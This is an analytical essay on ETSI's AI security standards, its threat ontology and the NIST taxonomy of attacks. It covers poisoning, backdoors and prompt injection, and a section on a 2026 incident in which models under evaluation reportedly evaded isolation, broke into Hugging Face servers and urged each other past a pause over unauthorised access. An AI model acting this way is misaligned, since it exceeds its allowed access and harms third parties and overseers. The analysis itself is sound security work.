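ETSI said it was working on a threat ontology because people disagree about what counts as an attack on AI. The version in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that they also disagree about how someone might create, host and propagate such an attack. There is good evidence of this disagreement. NIST and ETSI classify the Tay case differently, and ETSI's own problem statement puts the same misread stop sign under two different properties. ENISA reports that standards bodies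 have a similar concern, that people know too little about applying existing security techniques to AI, and that these bodies have responded with ad hoc reports and guidance.

It is less clear whether the reports have resolved the disagreement. ETSI's group published its threat ontology in January 2022, but according to AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the scope of the 2025 specification still contains the words "currently, there is no common understanding". The committee may have copied them from the old work item. Two months after the specification came out, Cadzow used the past tense, saying that a common understanding was missing when ETSI started.

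To illustrate the second premise, suppose a standard required that "the supplier shall protect the system against attacks on AI". One tester might send altered images to the model, another might look for poisoned training data, and a third might try to fool the company's staff with a synthetic voice. All three could defend their choice, so a buyer could infer little from a pass in one test about the results of the others. If the standard defines a threat as an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset, the supplier can at least list the combinations that apply to its product, and the testers can work from the same list.

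The definitions don't have to come from a separate report, because every ETSI document has a clause for terms and a specification could define what it needs there. The better argument for a separate text is that several documents need the same terms. If the documents on testing, data supply and countermeasures each had their own definition of "poisoning", a supplier could comply with one and violate another through the same act. But a shared specification would prevent this as well as a shared report would.

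Judged by ETSI's own procedure, the third premise is the weakest. A report is much quicker to approve than a European Standard, but a technical specification goes through the same approval process as a technical report, and a group specification the same process as a group report. To revise either a report or a specification, the drafting group opens a new work item, changes the text and approves it again.

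If reports are quicker, the drafting must be the reason. It seems plausible that members argue less over a description than over a requirement. A company that might later have to meet a requirement will consider what it would cost, whether a competitor would find it easier to meet and whether it touches anyone's patents. For the purposes of its patent policy, ETSI treats a group specification like a technical specification, but it has no such rule for group reports.

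ETSI's dates offer little support for the idea that its group agreed quickly because its texts were only informative. The group took just under 14 months from its first meeting to finish the problem statement, and about 27 months to publish the threat ontology. The committee later took 15 months to turn the ontology into a specification, but it would probably have needed longer if most of the text had not already existed. The comparison is also limited because problem statements and ontologies are different kinds of work.

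According to Converge Digest, the ETSI group's founders planned to model their problem statement on one that ETSI had produced for the security of network functions virtualisation, the practice of running telephone-network equipment as software on ordinary servers. They called that earlier document highly influential. Because they were about to produce a similar document themselves, their description is better evidence of what they hoped for than of what such documents achieve.

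### The order in practice

Research on other technologies gives some support to the idea that terms come first. A 2009 study of nanotechnology in Germany by Knut Blind and Stephan Gauch matched kinds of standard to phases of innovation. Terminology standards help researchers communicate during basic research. Measurement and testing standards become useful in applied research, interface standards during development, and quality and compatibility standards once products spread. Each phase relies on the ones before it. For example, two laboratories can't compare measurements of a particle's size until they agree on what counts as a particle.

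This linear model is simplified, and AI doesn't fit it well. Machine learning was in mass-market products long before ETSI tried to define attacks on it, so basic research, development and sales were happening at the same time. Developers had to protect systems already in use while the terminology was unsettled.

ETSI's own documents follow the model only in part. The group published its problem statement in December 2020, then a report on mitigation strategies (ETSI, 2021) in March 2021. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (ETSI, 2021) followed in August, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (ETSI, 2022) in January 2022. So the group described how to counter the threats ten months before it published its classification of them. The problem statement did list attack types, which was apparently enough of a basis for the mitigation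 report.

Security testing fits the sequence better. The group planned to base its testing work on the ontology, and the testing report came out later.

### What became of the first five reports

The technical committee took over these subjects in December 2023. The dates of the new documents come from Cadzow's list of the committee's publications and from ETSI's texts.

| Subject | The group's document | The committee's document | Time between them |
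|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001, January 2022 | TS 104 050, March 2025 | 38 months |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002, August 2021 | TR 104 048, January 2025 | 41 months |
| Security testing | GR SAI 003, in preparation in January 2021 | TR 104 066, July 2024 | – |
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004, December 2020 | TR 104 221, January 2025 | 49 months |
| Mitigation strategies | GR SAI 005, March 2021 | TR 104 222, July 2024 | 40 months |

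Only the threat ontology became a specification. The current Directives would have permitted more, since a committee that inherits a group's document can reissue it as any type from a special report to a European Standard. Publishing a report makes sense for the problem statement, which names no measures that a supplier could adopt. It is more surprising for mitigation and testing, which are closest to what a supplier or tester does, and the 2021 plans for testing had included a specification.

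A report can also lead to requirements more directly. In April 2024 the committee published TR 104 225, a report on privacy in machine-learning systems. A year later, Cadzow listed a proposal to extend that text with binding provisions, for example on how to ensure that data removed from an AI system can't be recovered. This path fits the argument for reports, but in May 2025 it was still only a proposal.

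The committee used other material for its main set of requirements, TS 104 223, which Cadzow traces to a code of practice that came out of a UK-led consultation. So the table shows what happened to the five documents but can't show how much they influenced the requirements that ETSI eventually wrote.

### Four years instead of one

ETSI (2021) announced the problem statement on 13 January 2021. At about that time, the group's chair, Alex Leadbeater, estimated in an interview with embedded.com that the technical specifications containing the requirements were about another 12 months away. He expected the first specification on security testing by the end of the second or third quarter. The source for the interview, *ETSI Unveils First AI Security Standard Blueprint*, seems to be a repost, so the exact wording may have changed.

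Counting from the announcement, the specifications should have appeared around January 2022. ETSI completed TS 104 050 on 4 March 2025, almost 50 months after the announcement, but that document requires almost nothing of a supplier. A fairer comparison is TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which dates from April 2025, 51 months after the announcement and more than four times the estimate. The text on security testing appeared as a report, not a specification, in July 2024, about three years late.

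The move to a new committee in 2023 explains part of the delay, but the committee itself was not slow. AI Standards Hub dates the start of work on TS 104 050 to 4 December 2023, the draft to April 2024 and publication to March 2025. The whole process took about 15 months, near the short end of the 12 to 36 months given for a specification's life cycle in ETSI (2022) workshop slides. Most of the delay therefore built up before the committee existed. The group could have set technical requirements in group specifications, but in its first years it concentrated on reports.

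The timing mattered because European legislation was advancing. According to the same ETSI slides, the Commission had drafted a request for AI standards in May 2022 and would need the specifications by October 2024. ETSI was not invited to work on that request, so its pace can't have delayed those standards. The effect on buyers was more direct. For four years after the problem statement came out, a hospital or bank had no ETSI baseline requirements for AI security to cite in a contract.

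Defenders of the slower approach can argue that waiting kept ETSI from publishing requirements that would soon have been outdated. A specification from January 2022 would probably have covered poisoned data and altered images but not prompt injection, and ChatGPT appeared that November.

That reply is weaker for technical specifications, because the committee that wrote one can revise it without a vote of the wider membership. ETSI describes a technical specification as the type of document to use when speed matters. An early specification on poisoning would have given suppliers something to follow in 2022, and the committee could have added prompt injection a year or two later. The case for delay is much stronger for European Standards, because any revision beyond editorial changes needs another national vote.

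### How reports age

A report can also preserve an early description of a problem. For example, ETSI kept the 2020 list of attack types in the 2025 problem statement.

ETSI's rules partly explain this. When a committee revises a document inherited from a group, it has to start from the full existing text. That saves work and avoids reopening old disagreements, but it also means that a sentence stays unless somebody proposes to change it. The committee responsible for a European Standard has to review it at least every five years, but technical reports have no such deadline. A committee revises them when the need arises, which in practice depends on whether somebody notices the need and volunteers. The old version can stay publicly available after the new one appears, so readers may keep citing it.

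Some reports do stay current. Cadzow told his audience in 2025 that the committee's catalogue of organisations in AI security is "published" at each of its meetings (the quotation marks are his). But adding an organisation to a catalogue is easier than rethinking a classification, because the other entries don't have to change.

As a result, ETSI's requirements are now more up to date than the report written to prepare for them. In January 2026, ETSI announced its European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, and named indirect prompt injection among the risks (ETSI, 2026). A reader who starts with the problem statement, as its title suggests, will learn about the threats of 2020 and find prompt injection only in the requirements. ETSI could fix this by publishing a new edition of the report, which would need only the committee's approval.

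### Who takes part

The disclaimer on the problem statement raises the question of whose views it contains. Security Informed names five founding members of the group: the telephone companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the consultancy Cadzow Communications. None had AI model development as its main business, and none was a consumer or patient organisation. Others joined later, so the list does not show who approved each report.

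Founders have real influence under the current rules, which may differ in detail from those of 2019. As few as four members can propose a group. They draft its terms of reference, including who may vote and how much each vote weighs, and ETSI's Director-General approves the terms. Non-members who sign an agreement can join the discussion but cannot vote, and they may have to pay a fee for each meeting.

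Under the rules, such groups also should not deal with health, safety, the environment, the public interest or the basic legal and economic interests of consumers. Presumably this is because so few people have to agree. The problem statement comes close to these subjects when it discusses self-driving cars and medical decisions, in which the public has an obvious interest.

One answer to this objection is that outsiders can comment before anything becomes a European Standard. During the 84-day consultation, comments come from the national organisations and from European bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. A single technical comment is enough to set the vote aside, and if the parties disagree about whether a comment is technical, the view of the body that made it prevails.

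The answer is only partly convincing, because the outsiders see a finished draft whose terms others have already chosen. A consumer organisation could object that a requirement is too weak, but it would have a harder time arguing in the final weeks that "security" should include unfair treatment by a biased model, since ETSI's group treated bias as mostly a separate matter in 2020. The drafters also decide whether a change is minor or substantial. Early participation matters most for the reports that fix the definitions, even though they look the least important. The easiest remedy would be to invite the same outside bodies to comment on those reports.

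### NIST's report as an end product

NIST could classify attacks without having to write a specification afterward. In October 2019, the month ETSI's group first met, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as IR 8269. It never issued a final version under that number, but continued the work as AI 100-2, which it published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025. The 2025 edition is the classification by Vassilev and colleagues.

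NIST offers its taxonomy as a common language for people who write other standards and practical guides. It serves the same purpose as an ETSI technical report and faces some of the same criticisms. More than four years passed between the first draft and the final text, so ETSI is not alone in taking a long time to prepare such documents. But NIST published a revision only 14 months later that took account of newer attacks on generative AI, which ETSI's revision of its problem statement two months earlier did not. The comparison suggests that reports go out of date for lack of people to rewrite them, and that calling a text informative does not by itself keep it current.

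## The structure of ETSI's AI threat ontology

An ontology, in computing, describes the concepts in a field and how they relate to each other. ETSI published its ontology of threats involving AI as a group report in 2022 (GR SAI 001) and as a technical specification in 2025 (TS 104 050), and the two share most of their text. Both extend an older, general method for rating the risks to computer and communication systems. A different ETSI committee maintains that method, and the current edition is *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025).

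### What a tree of threats leaves out

The TVRA method sorts threats into four groups:

- Interception: someone eavesdrops on a communication.
- Manipulation: someone poses as another party (masquerade), fabricates information (forgery), gains unauthorised access, or causes the loss or corruption of information.
- Repudiation: a party to an exchange later denies having taken part.
- Denial of service: an entity fails to do its job or prevents others from doing theirs.

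ETSI draws these groups as a tree in which every link means "is a". Forgery is a manipulation and manipulation is a threat, so forgery is a threat. Such a tree is a taxonomy, and it works well for sorting threats into categories. For example, ETSI puts data poisoning under corruption of information, and incomplete training data under loss of information.

Classifying an attack by threat type can also mislead an analyst. The TVRA method has a table of the security properties that each type of threat endangers, and for loss or corruption of information it marks integrity and availability but not confidentiality. The attack by Congzheng Song and colleagues, which hides real training data in a model, is a kind of poisoning that breaches confidentiality. An analyst who classified it as corruption and then used the table would check integrity and availability instead of confidentiality.

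Many attacks don't fit on a single branch. An attacker often has to intercept a bank customer's password before masquerading as that customer, and may have to masquerade as an employee to corrupt the bank's data. The tree contains interception, masquerade and corruption, but it has no link to show that one requires another. Side-channel attacks are also hard to place, because the attacker learns a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes, and may then use it to carry out a threat on another branch.

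Trust doesn't appear in the tree, because it holds between parties and the tree contains only threats. Trust is also often one-sided. ETSI gives the example of a pupil who is expected to trust a teacher, although the teacher is not expected to trust the pupil. An ontology can keep the tree and add relations such as trust.

### Classes, attributes and relations

An ontology has classes (kinds of thing), attributes that describe the members of a class, and relations between classes. In one of ETSI's examples, a device belongs to the class "network object" and the subclass "router", and has the name "Router-1" and at least one Ethernet port.

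Ransomware is another concept whose class people could easily disagree about. ETSI puts it in the class "threat", under denial of service, with file encryption as an attribute. But the TVRA method counts viruses and trojans as threat agents, and ransomware is similar malicious software. Ransomware would then be the threat agent, and encrypting the files would be the threat.

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard for such descriptions, expresses each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. ETSI's example is "ThreatAgent enacts Threat", which also has a reverse form, "Threat is enacted by ThreatAgent". If $N$ is the set of things and classes and $R$ the set of relations, the whole description is a set of triples

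$$G \subseteq N \times R \times N$$

and every relation $r$ can have an inverse $r^{-1}$, so that $(a, r, b)$ is true exactly when $(b, r^{-1}, a)$ is true.

This form is useful because a program can search it. If a company described its systems in triples, it could search for every asset that has a weakness some threat exploits and that no countermeasure protects. The answer would be only as complete as the description. ETSI gives the example of an ontology of the nightshade family, which relates the potato to the tomato but does not allow anyone to infer that poutine, a potato dish, exists.

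### The core model

ETSI took its central diagram from the TVRA method without changing it.

| Class | Meaning | Main relation |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything of value to the organisation, whether physical, human or logical | A system is an aggregation of assets |
| Weakness | A flaw in an asset | An asset may have weaknesses |
| Threat agent | An "entity that can adversely act on an asset" | A threat agent enacts a threat |
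| Threat | An adverse action by a threat agent on an asset | A threat exploits a weakness |
| Vulnerability | A weakness together with one or more threats that can exploit it | Exploiting a vulnerability may lead to an incident |
| Unwanted incident | A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example | An incident breaks a security objective |
| Countermeasure | A measure against a threat | A countermeasure protects an asset |

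By these definitions, a weakness that nobody can exploit is not a vulnerability. A model may be easy to fool with altered images, but if it only receives images from a sealed camera in a locked room, an analyst could reasonably record the weakness without counting it as a vulnerability. The TVRA method also treats a countermeasure as a special kind of asset, so it can have weaknesses of its own, as a spam filter does.

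The diagram doesn't solve the problems that ETSI found in the tree. None of its relations connects one threat with another, so an analyst still can't record that a masquerade requires an interception. It also has no relation for trust. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, which ETSI discusses at some length, has a "composite" entry type for weaknesses that must all be present together. ETSI could have adopted something similar for threats.

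A larger gap is that ETSI defines no special class for AI as the asset under attack, though it defines one for an AI attacker and another for an AI countermeasure. In the text, ETSI calls training data a core asset and describes in detail how attackers can corrupt it. But the formal model puts training data and trained models in the same general class as any other asset, such as a router.

### A poisoning attack in triples

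ETSI writes out only the triple about threat agents and threats, so a complete example better illustrates what the vocabulary can describe. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on incoming mail, and a spammer uses the method of Blaine Nelson's group to send it spam full of ordinary words. After retraining, the filter begins to block invoices and contracts.

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
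| Spammer-1 | is a | ThreatAgent |
| Filter-1 | is an aggregation of | TrainingSet-1 |
| Filter-1 | is an aggregation of | Model-1 |
| TrainingSet-1 | has | UncheckedMail-1 |
| UncheckedMail-1 | is a | Weakness |
| Poisoning-1 | is a | InformationCorruption |
| Spammer-1 | enacts | Poisoning-1 |
| Poisoning-1 | modifies | TrainingSet-1 |
| Poisoning-1 | exploits | UncheckedMail-1 |
| Vulnerability-1 | is composed of | UncheckedMail-1 |
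| Vulnerability-1 | is composed of | Poisoning-1 |
| Vulnerability-1 | may lead to | BlockedInvoices-1 |
| BlockedInvoices-1 | is a | UnwantedIncident |
| SampleCheck-1 | is a | Countermeasure |
| SampleCheck-1 | protects | TrainingSet-1 |

The triples record who did what to which asset, and an auditor could see at once that the company's only countermeasure protects the training set. But a program that searched for everything Poisoning-1 affects would return the training set and not the model, because the triple "Model-1 is trained on TrainingSet-1" is missing. The attack works because of that link, but the ontology's core model has no relation for it.

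With two extra relations, a program could follow the damage:

$$\text{modifies}(t,d) \land \text{trainedOn}(m,d) \Rightarrow \text{mayAffect}(t,m)$$

$$\text{mayAffect}(t,m) \land \text{derivedFrom}(m',m) \Rightarrow \text{mayAffect}(t,m')$$

Here $t$ is a threat, $d$ a data set and $m$ a model. The second rule covers a model $m'$ that another company built by adapting $m$. ETSI covers both points in prose, explaining that a compromised data set leads to a compromised model through training, and that a poisoned model can carry the effect into other environments even after fine-tuning on local data. These facts distinguish threats to AI from other threats, but the formal part of the ontology omits them.

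### The AI threat agent

In the 2022 report, ETSI modelled an AI attacker as an "instance" of a threat agent, but the 2025 specification calls it a "specialisation". An instance is an individual (Router-1 is an instance of a router), whereas a specialisation is a narrower class (routers are a specialisation of network objects). Taken literally, the 2022 wording made "AI threat agent" the name of a single individual, so an analyst could not have listed two different AI attackers under it. The new wording allows any number of AI attackers, all of which inherit the relation "enacts".

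ETSI gives the class three abilities, "Observe", "React" and "Learn", and one attribute, a data model. An AI attacker can watch how an attack goes and change the next one, and an AI countermeasure can adapt the defence in the same way. ETSI notes that intelligence does not help an attacker if there is only one way to carry out the attack and the defender can block it.

These abilities distinguish an AI attacker from a simple virus but not from a person. The general class of threat agents includes human burglars, fraudsters and spies, who also observe, react and learn. In a class diagram, a specialisation normally adds what the general class lacks, so ETSI's diagram implies that human attackers can't learn. Elsewhere ETSI gives speed, scale and automation as reasons to attack with AI, and these are better reasons. A defender would have learned more from a diagram that included them as attributes.

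It is also unclear when a program is a threat agent and when it is only a tool. Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing emails. The TVRA definition of a threat agent, an entity that can act on an asset, covers the fraudster and may also cover the model. But a note in the same document uses "threat agent" for "a specific means to enact a threat", which describes only the model. Two competent analysts could therefore describe the same fraud with different triples.

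### Aims and actors

ETSI sums up the aims of attacks on AI as forcing a model to "do, learn or reveal the wrong things". "Do" refers to evasion, as when a malware author alters a program so that an AI-based scanner classifies it as harmless. "Learn" refers to poisoning, which can ruin the model's performance generally or plant a backdoor. "Reveal" covers model extraction, model inversion and membership inference. The aims often go together. For example, a backdoor planted by poisoning later makes the model "do" the wrong thing.

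The formula is easy to remember and covers the attacks known in 2022 fairly well. It is harder to apply to indirect prompt injection, such as an email that gets an assistant to forward its owner's invoices. The email makes the model do the wrong thing, but the attacker wants information. ETSI limits "reveal" to information about the model and its training data, which excludes the invoices. A "sponge" input, which slows a model down, doesn't fit any of the aims as ETSI defines them, because the model may still answer correctly.

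For the people involved, ETSI lists five classes of actor and illustrates them with a face recognition system.

| Actor | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data owners | Own or look after the environment and its data | An IT organisation that uses face recognition for logins |
| System or model providers | Build the system, model or algorithm | The software vendor |
| Training data providers | Supply labelled data at any stage | A service that labels pictures of faces |
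| Consumers | Use the service | The organisation's employees |
| Outsiders | Can influence the system's inputs, on purpose or not | Guests, external attackers and insider threats |

One person can belong to several classes. Users of the Tay chatbot, for instance, were both consumers and training data providers. The name of the last class is misleading because the class includes insiders, but its definition is usefully broad and covers even the author of a web page who does not know about the assistant that will read it.

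ETSI presents this list under the heading "Trust model", but the list doesn't show who trusts whom. A few triples, such as "data owner trusts model provider", would have captured the one-sided relation that ETSI found missing from the tree. The five classes of actor are not connected to the core model, so readers have to work out which of them could be threat agents, though ETSI would presumably say that all of them could.

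### Is there a machine-readable version?

TS 104 050 describes RDF and the related Web Ontology Language (OWL), but it contains no RDF or OWL version of its own model. It provides diagrams, prose and a table of three basic RDF constructs. The specification doesn't assign web identifiers to its terms. Programs would need these identifiers to determine that two companies mean the same thing by "threat agent".

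The 2022 report reproduced a diagram that maps two ontologies for connected devices onto each other, class by class, so ETSI's members knew how this is done. ETSI also "strongly recommended" rewriting the TVRA documents in ontological form. It removed the recommendation from the 2025 text, although the TVRA method published a month earlier still presents its model as a diagram explained in words rather than as an ontology.

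TS 104 050 is a conceptual model that people can discuss but cannot query or check automatically for contradictions. It has some value, because a shared diagram helps a committee notice, for example, that a weakness and a vulnerability are different things. But ETSI itself attributes the benefit for standardisation to ontologies that are "formally modelled".

The specification does include an equation, offered "for illustrative purposes":

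$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \dots + \beta_nX_n + \mu, \qquad \beta_i \neq 0$$

$Y$ is the field that the ontology explains, each $X_i$ is a concept, each $\beta_i$ is that concept's relation to the field, and $\mu$ stands for concepts that are still unknown.

This is the form of a linear regression, and it fits an ontology badly. Coefficients are numbers and "enacts" isn't one, so the product of "enacts" and "threat agent" has no meaning. The equation also relates each concept only to $Y$, although ETSI wanted an ontology in order to relate concepts to each other. And since the order of terms in a sum makes no difference, the equation can't show that an interception has to come before a masquerade. Its one useful part is $\mu$, which marks the list of concepts as incomplete. A set of triples would have been more accurate and no harder to read.

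Careless editing also makes the specification harder to use. In 2022, ETSI based the class "threat" on the taxonomy in reference 5, which was the TVRA method. The 2025 text keeps that reference number, but reference 5 is now OWL, a language that has no threat taxonomy.

### What an analyst would have to do

The specification's two "shall" sentences require very little in practice. An analyst must consider AI in both offence and defence for each of four elements (threat agent, attack, weakness and vulnerability), and could comply by filling in eight boxes. A thorough analyst might find a problem this way, such as an AI-based scanner that introduces a new weakness, but writing "considered, not relevant" in every box would also comply.

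The duty to model an AI agent as a threat agent applies only "when in adversarial mode", a phrase that ETSI doesn't define. The lack of a definition hardly matters if a criminal has set a program to attack a bank, but it does matter if a program attacks without being told to.

### Likelihood and impact

The TVRA method calculates risk as the product of two factors:

$$\text{risk} = \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood}$$

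ETSI asserts that AI changes only the likelihood of an attack and that the impact is "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack". It supports this with a case in which criminals used AI software to imitate a voice and persuaded an employee of an energy company to transfer $240,000. The company would have lost the same sum to a gifted human mimic.

The 2022 report supported part of this claim with an argument about AI in the system under attack. ETSI reasoned that if a system serves the same purpose with or without AI, its failure does the same harm, but if adding AI changes the purpose, the impact very likely changes too. For example, a hospital that uses AI to sort its post can go back to sorting by hand, but one that has redesigned its emergency department around an AI system can't easily do without it. ETSI deleted the chapter containing this argument from the specification, which keeps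 the general conclusion but not the exception for systems whose purpose changes.

ETSI's claim that attackers' use of AI is unlikely to change the impact of attacks is true in a narrow sense, since two attacks that destroy the same files cause the same loss. But the damage from a real attack also depends on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. If an outage costs a firm $c$ per hour and lasts $h$ hours, the impact is at least $c \times h$, and an attacker that adapts to each repair can increase $h$. ETSI itself expects attacks with AI to be harder to respond to "in a timely manner", and says so in the same sentence as its claim about impact.

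Attacking many targets at once can also increase the harm at each one. A hospital under attack can send its patients to another hospital. If AI allows a criminal to attack every hospital in a region on the same day, patients have nowhere to go, and the harm at each hospital is greater than if it had been the only target. ETSI could count the attacks separately and treat the increase as a higher likelihood of attack, but the analysis of each hospital would then omit the most serious harm, which comes from having no other hospital to take its patients.

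ETSI's rule that AI raises the likelihood of an attack but not its impact is simple for analysts to use. It seems right for phishing, where attackers mostly use AI to commit ordinary fraud in larger quantities. As a general rule it is risky, because an attack that already has the highest likelihood rating could never become a greater risk, however capable the attacker's AI. It would be nearly as simple, and more accurate, to say that AI mainly raises likelihood, and can raise impact when it increases the speed, spread or duration of an attack.

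### "Decades away"

ETSI limits the ontology to weak or narrow AI, which it describes as software for "specific, pre-defined, reasoning tasks". It reasoned in 2022 that independent sentience was probably "decades away at least". In an annex the same year, it also gave artificial general intelligence, the ability to handle any intellectual task at a human level, "a low likelihood of actualisation" for the document's purposes.

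In the first statement, ETSI conflates sentience with general ability. Sentience is the capacity for experience, and a program could handle a very wide range of tasks without experiencing anything. So even if ETSI is right about sentience, it doesn't follow that AI systems will stay narrow.

ETSI defines narrow AI as "applying intelligence to only one context", such as driving or speech recognition, which excludes many language models. A model that translates letters, writes software and searches the web works in many contexts, whether or not it matches a human in all of them. Such models were in wide use by March 2025, when the specification came out, so its scope was already out of date.

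Parts of the ontology still hold despite ETSI's mistake of restricting it to narrow AI, since a broad system can observe, react and learn as well as a narrow one. But the restriction let ETSI assume that a person always directs the program. For instance, ETSI writes that if an attack with AI fails, a sufficiently motivated attacker may still be able to carry it out by hand.

### The Hugging Face incident

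An attack in July 2026 had no such person behind it, as far as anyone has established. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Some safeguards were switched off, but other controls were supposed to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, where they ran code on dozens of servers. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July and calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation.

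Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data sets. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the incident, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence that no person chose the target comes largely from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the story is told. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) notes that they did so at OpenAI's request and looked only at events from 7 to 13 July.

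TVRA defines a threat agent as an entity that can adversely act on an asset. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this definition, which doesn't require a threat agent to be human, act with malice or even choose its target. ETSI also explicitly includes AI agents that act in combination. The triple "Agents-1 enacts UnauthorisedAccess-1" therefore describes the attack correctly.

The specification's phrase "adversarial mode" is harder to apply. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software inside a test, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. If the phrase means that someone has assigned an AI to attack a particular target, the agents weren't in adversarial mode towards Hugging Face, and the requirement to model them as threat agents didn't apply. If it means that an AI is acting against somebody's asset, they were. ETSI should adopt the second meaning, because a victim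 can see what is happening to its servers but not what the AI was told to do.

OpenAI's place in the model is less obvious. Among the five classes of actor, it was the model provider, and from Hugging Face's point of view it was an outsider. It would be a stretch to say that OpenAI enacted the threat, since it did not direct anything at Hugging Face, but it built the agents, started the tests and ran the controls that failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI itself records that on 27 June staff investigated an alert from an evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not be stopped.

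The core model has no relation, such as "operates" or "is responsible for", that connects a threat agent to a company. Such a relation would be useful even in a threat analysis that aims only to protect assets and leaves responsibility to the courts, because the operator is often the only party that can switch the attacker off. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face a day later, a week after the agents had broken in. In RDF, an analyst can record a model as both an asset and a possible threat agent. An analyst at OpenAI who had done this for the models under test would have had a reason to ask whom the models could harm outside the company.

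The ontology also lacks a relation between threat agents. OpenAI found that the agents adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Describing this requires a predicate like "directs" or "influences", and a way to give a threat agent a goal. In the ontology, an AI threat agent has a data model but no goal, perhaps because ETSI expected a person to supply one.

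This affects the choice of countermeasures. The deterrents that ETSI lists for an analyst to recommend include making an attack a crime and having the police "capture and prosecute the threat agent". Prosecution may deter a spammer, but it can't deter a model under evaluation. In a case like this one, the deterrent has to apply to the company that runs the model, and the core diagram doesn't show that company.

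## Do the threat taxonomies agree?

ETSI's ontology is one of several schemes for classifying attacks on AI systems. NIST, MITRE and OWASP each publish one too, and ISO and IEC have been drafting their own guidance. These bodies describe mostly the same attacks but group them differently, some by what the attacker wants, some by what the attacker does at each step, and some by what the developer got wrong.

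### What makes a taxonomy good

Computer security had this problem before AI did. In the 1990s, organisations that collected reports of break-ins couldn't combine or compare them because each used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, listed six properties of a satisfactory taxonomy:

- Mutually exclusive: a case that belongs to one class belongs to no other.
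- Exhaustive: the classes together cover every case.
- Unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough that nobody is unsure where a case goes.
- Repeatable: different people who classify the same case get the same result.
- Accepted: the classes are logical and intuitive enough to win general approval.
- Useful: the result tells people something about the field.

Taken together, the first two mean that every case $x$ falls into exactly one of the classes $C_1, \dots, C_k$:

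$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[x \in C_i] = 1$$

If the sum is 0 for some case, the taxonomy has a gap, and if it is 2 or more, classes overlap.

Howard and Longstaff found that earlier schemes mostly failed this test. One listed 24 terms, including both viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that runs when a condition is met), although a virus may contain a logic bomb. Schemes with only three classes, such as corruption, leakage and denial, were easier to apply but gave little insight. Even a list without overlapping terms would be hard to apply, because real attackers combine methods, which puts a single attack in several classes.

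Howard and Longstaff divided an incident into parts and classified each one separately. The parts are the attacker, the tool used, the vulnerability exploited, the action, its target, the unauthorised result and the attacker's objective. An analyst then answers several narrow questions instead of choosing one label for the whole incident. Howard and Longstaff still expected any taxonomy to fall short on some of the six properties, since it only approximates reality.

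### NIST: goals, capabilities and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues also classify an attack by the type of AI system it targets, the stage of the system's life cycle at which it occurs, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows.

They separate predictive AI, such as a classifier, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. Attackers of either kind may aim to damage availability, integrity or privacy. Generative AI has a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system, for example by tricking a chatbot into giving instructions it would normally refuse.

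For generative systems, the attacker may have four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and "resource control", the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. The list for predictive systems has six entries, but "label limit" is really a restriction. It describes an attacker who can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

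The drafters based this taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They counted more than 11,000 works on the subject since 2021 and chose the attacks that researchers had studied most and that still work. They don't claim to be exhaustive. The taxonomy therefore reflects what researchers like to study, which may differ from what criminals do. The section on poisoning describes dozens of laboratory attacks and three real cases, which involved the Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In the VirusTotal case, which MITRE had documented, someone uploaded many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

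The categories of predictive and generative AI overlap because, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, people also use generative models for predictive tasks. Suppose a company uses a language model as its spam filter, and a spammer hides the sentence "this message is legitimate" in an email. The definitions allow us to classify this attack as evasion, if we count the filter as predictive AI, or as indirect prompt injection, if we count it as generative AI.

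Direct and indirect prompt injection can also be hard to tell apart. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user, and in an indirect one, the attacker works through resources that the model reads. If a user copies a paragraph from a website into a chatbot, unaware that it contains a hidden instruction, the attack falls between the two because the attacker isn't the user but the text arrives as the user's input.

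The NIST index also assigns identifiers to attacks inconsistently. Indirect prompt injection has the same identifier, NISTAML.015, under availability, integrity and privacy, but model poisoning has three: .011 for availability, .026 for integrity and .051 for attacks through the supply chain. So an identifier sometimes stands for a method and sometimes for a method combined with a goal or a route. Two organisations that count attacks by identifier would first have to decide whether to add the three kinds of model poisoning together. NIST may change the index. Since June 2025, the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page of the report where the index begins.

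### ATLAS: the steps of an attack

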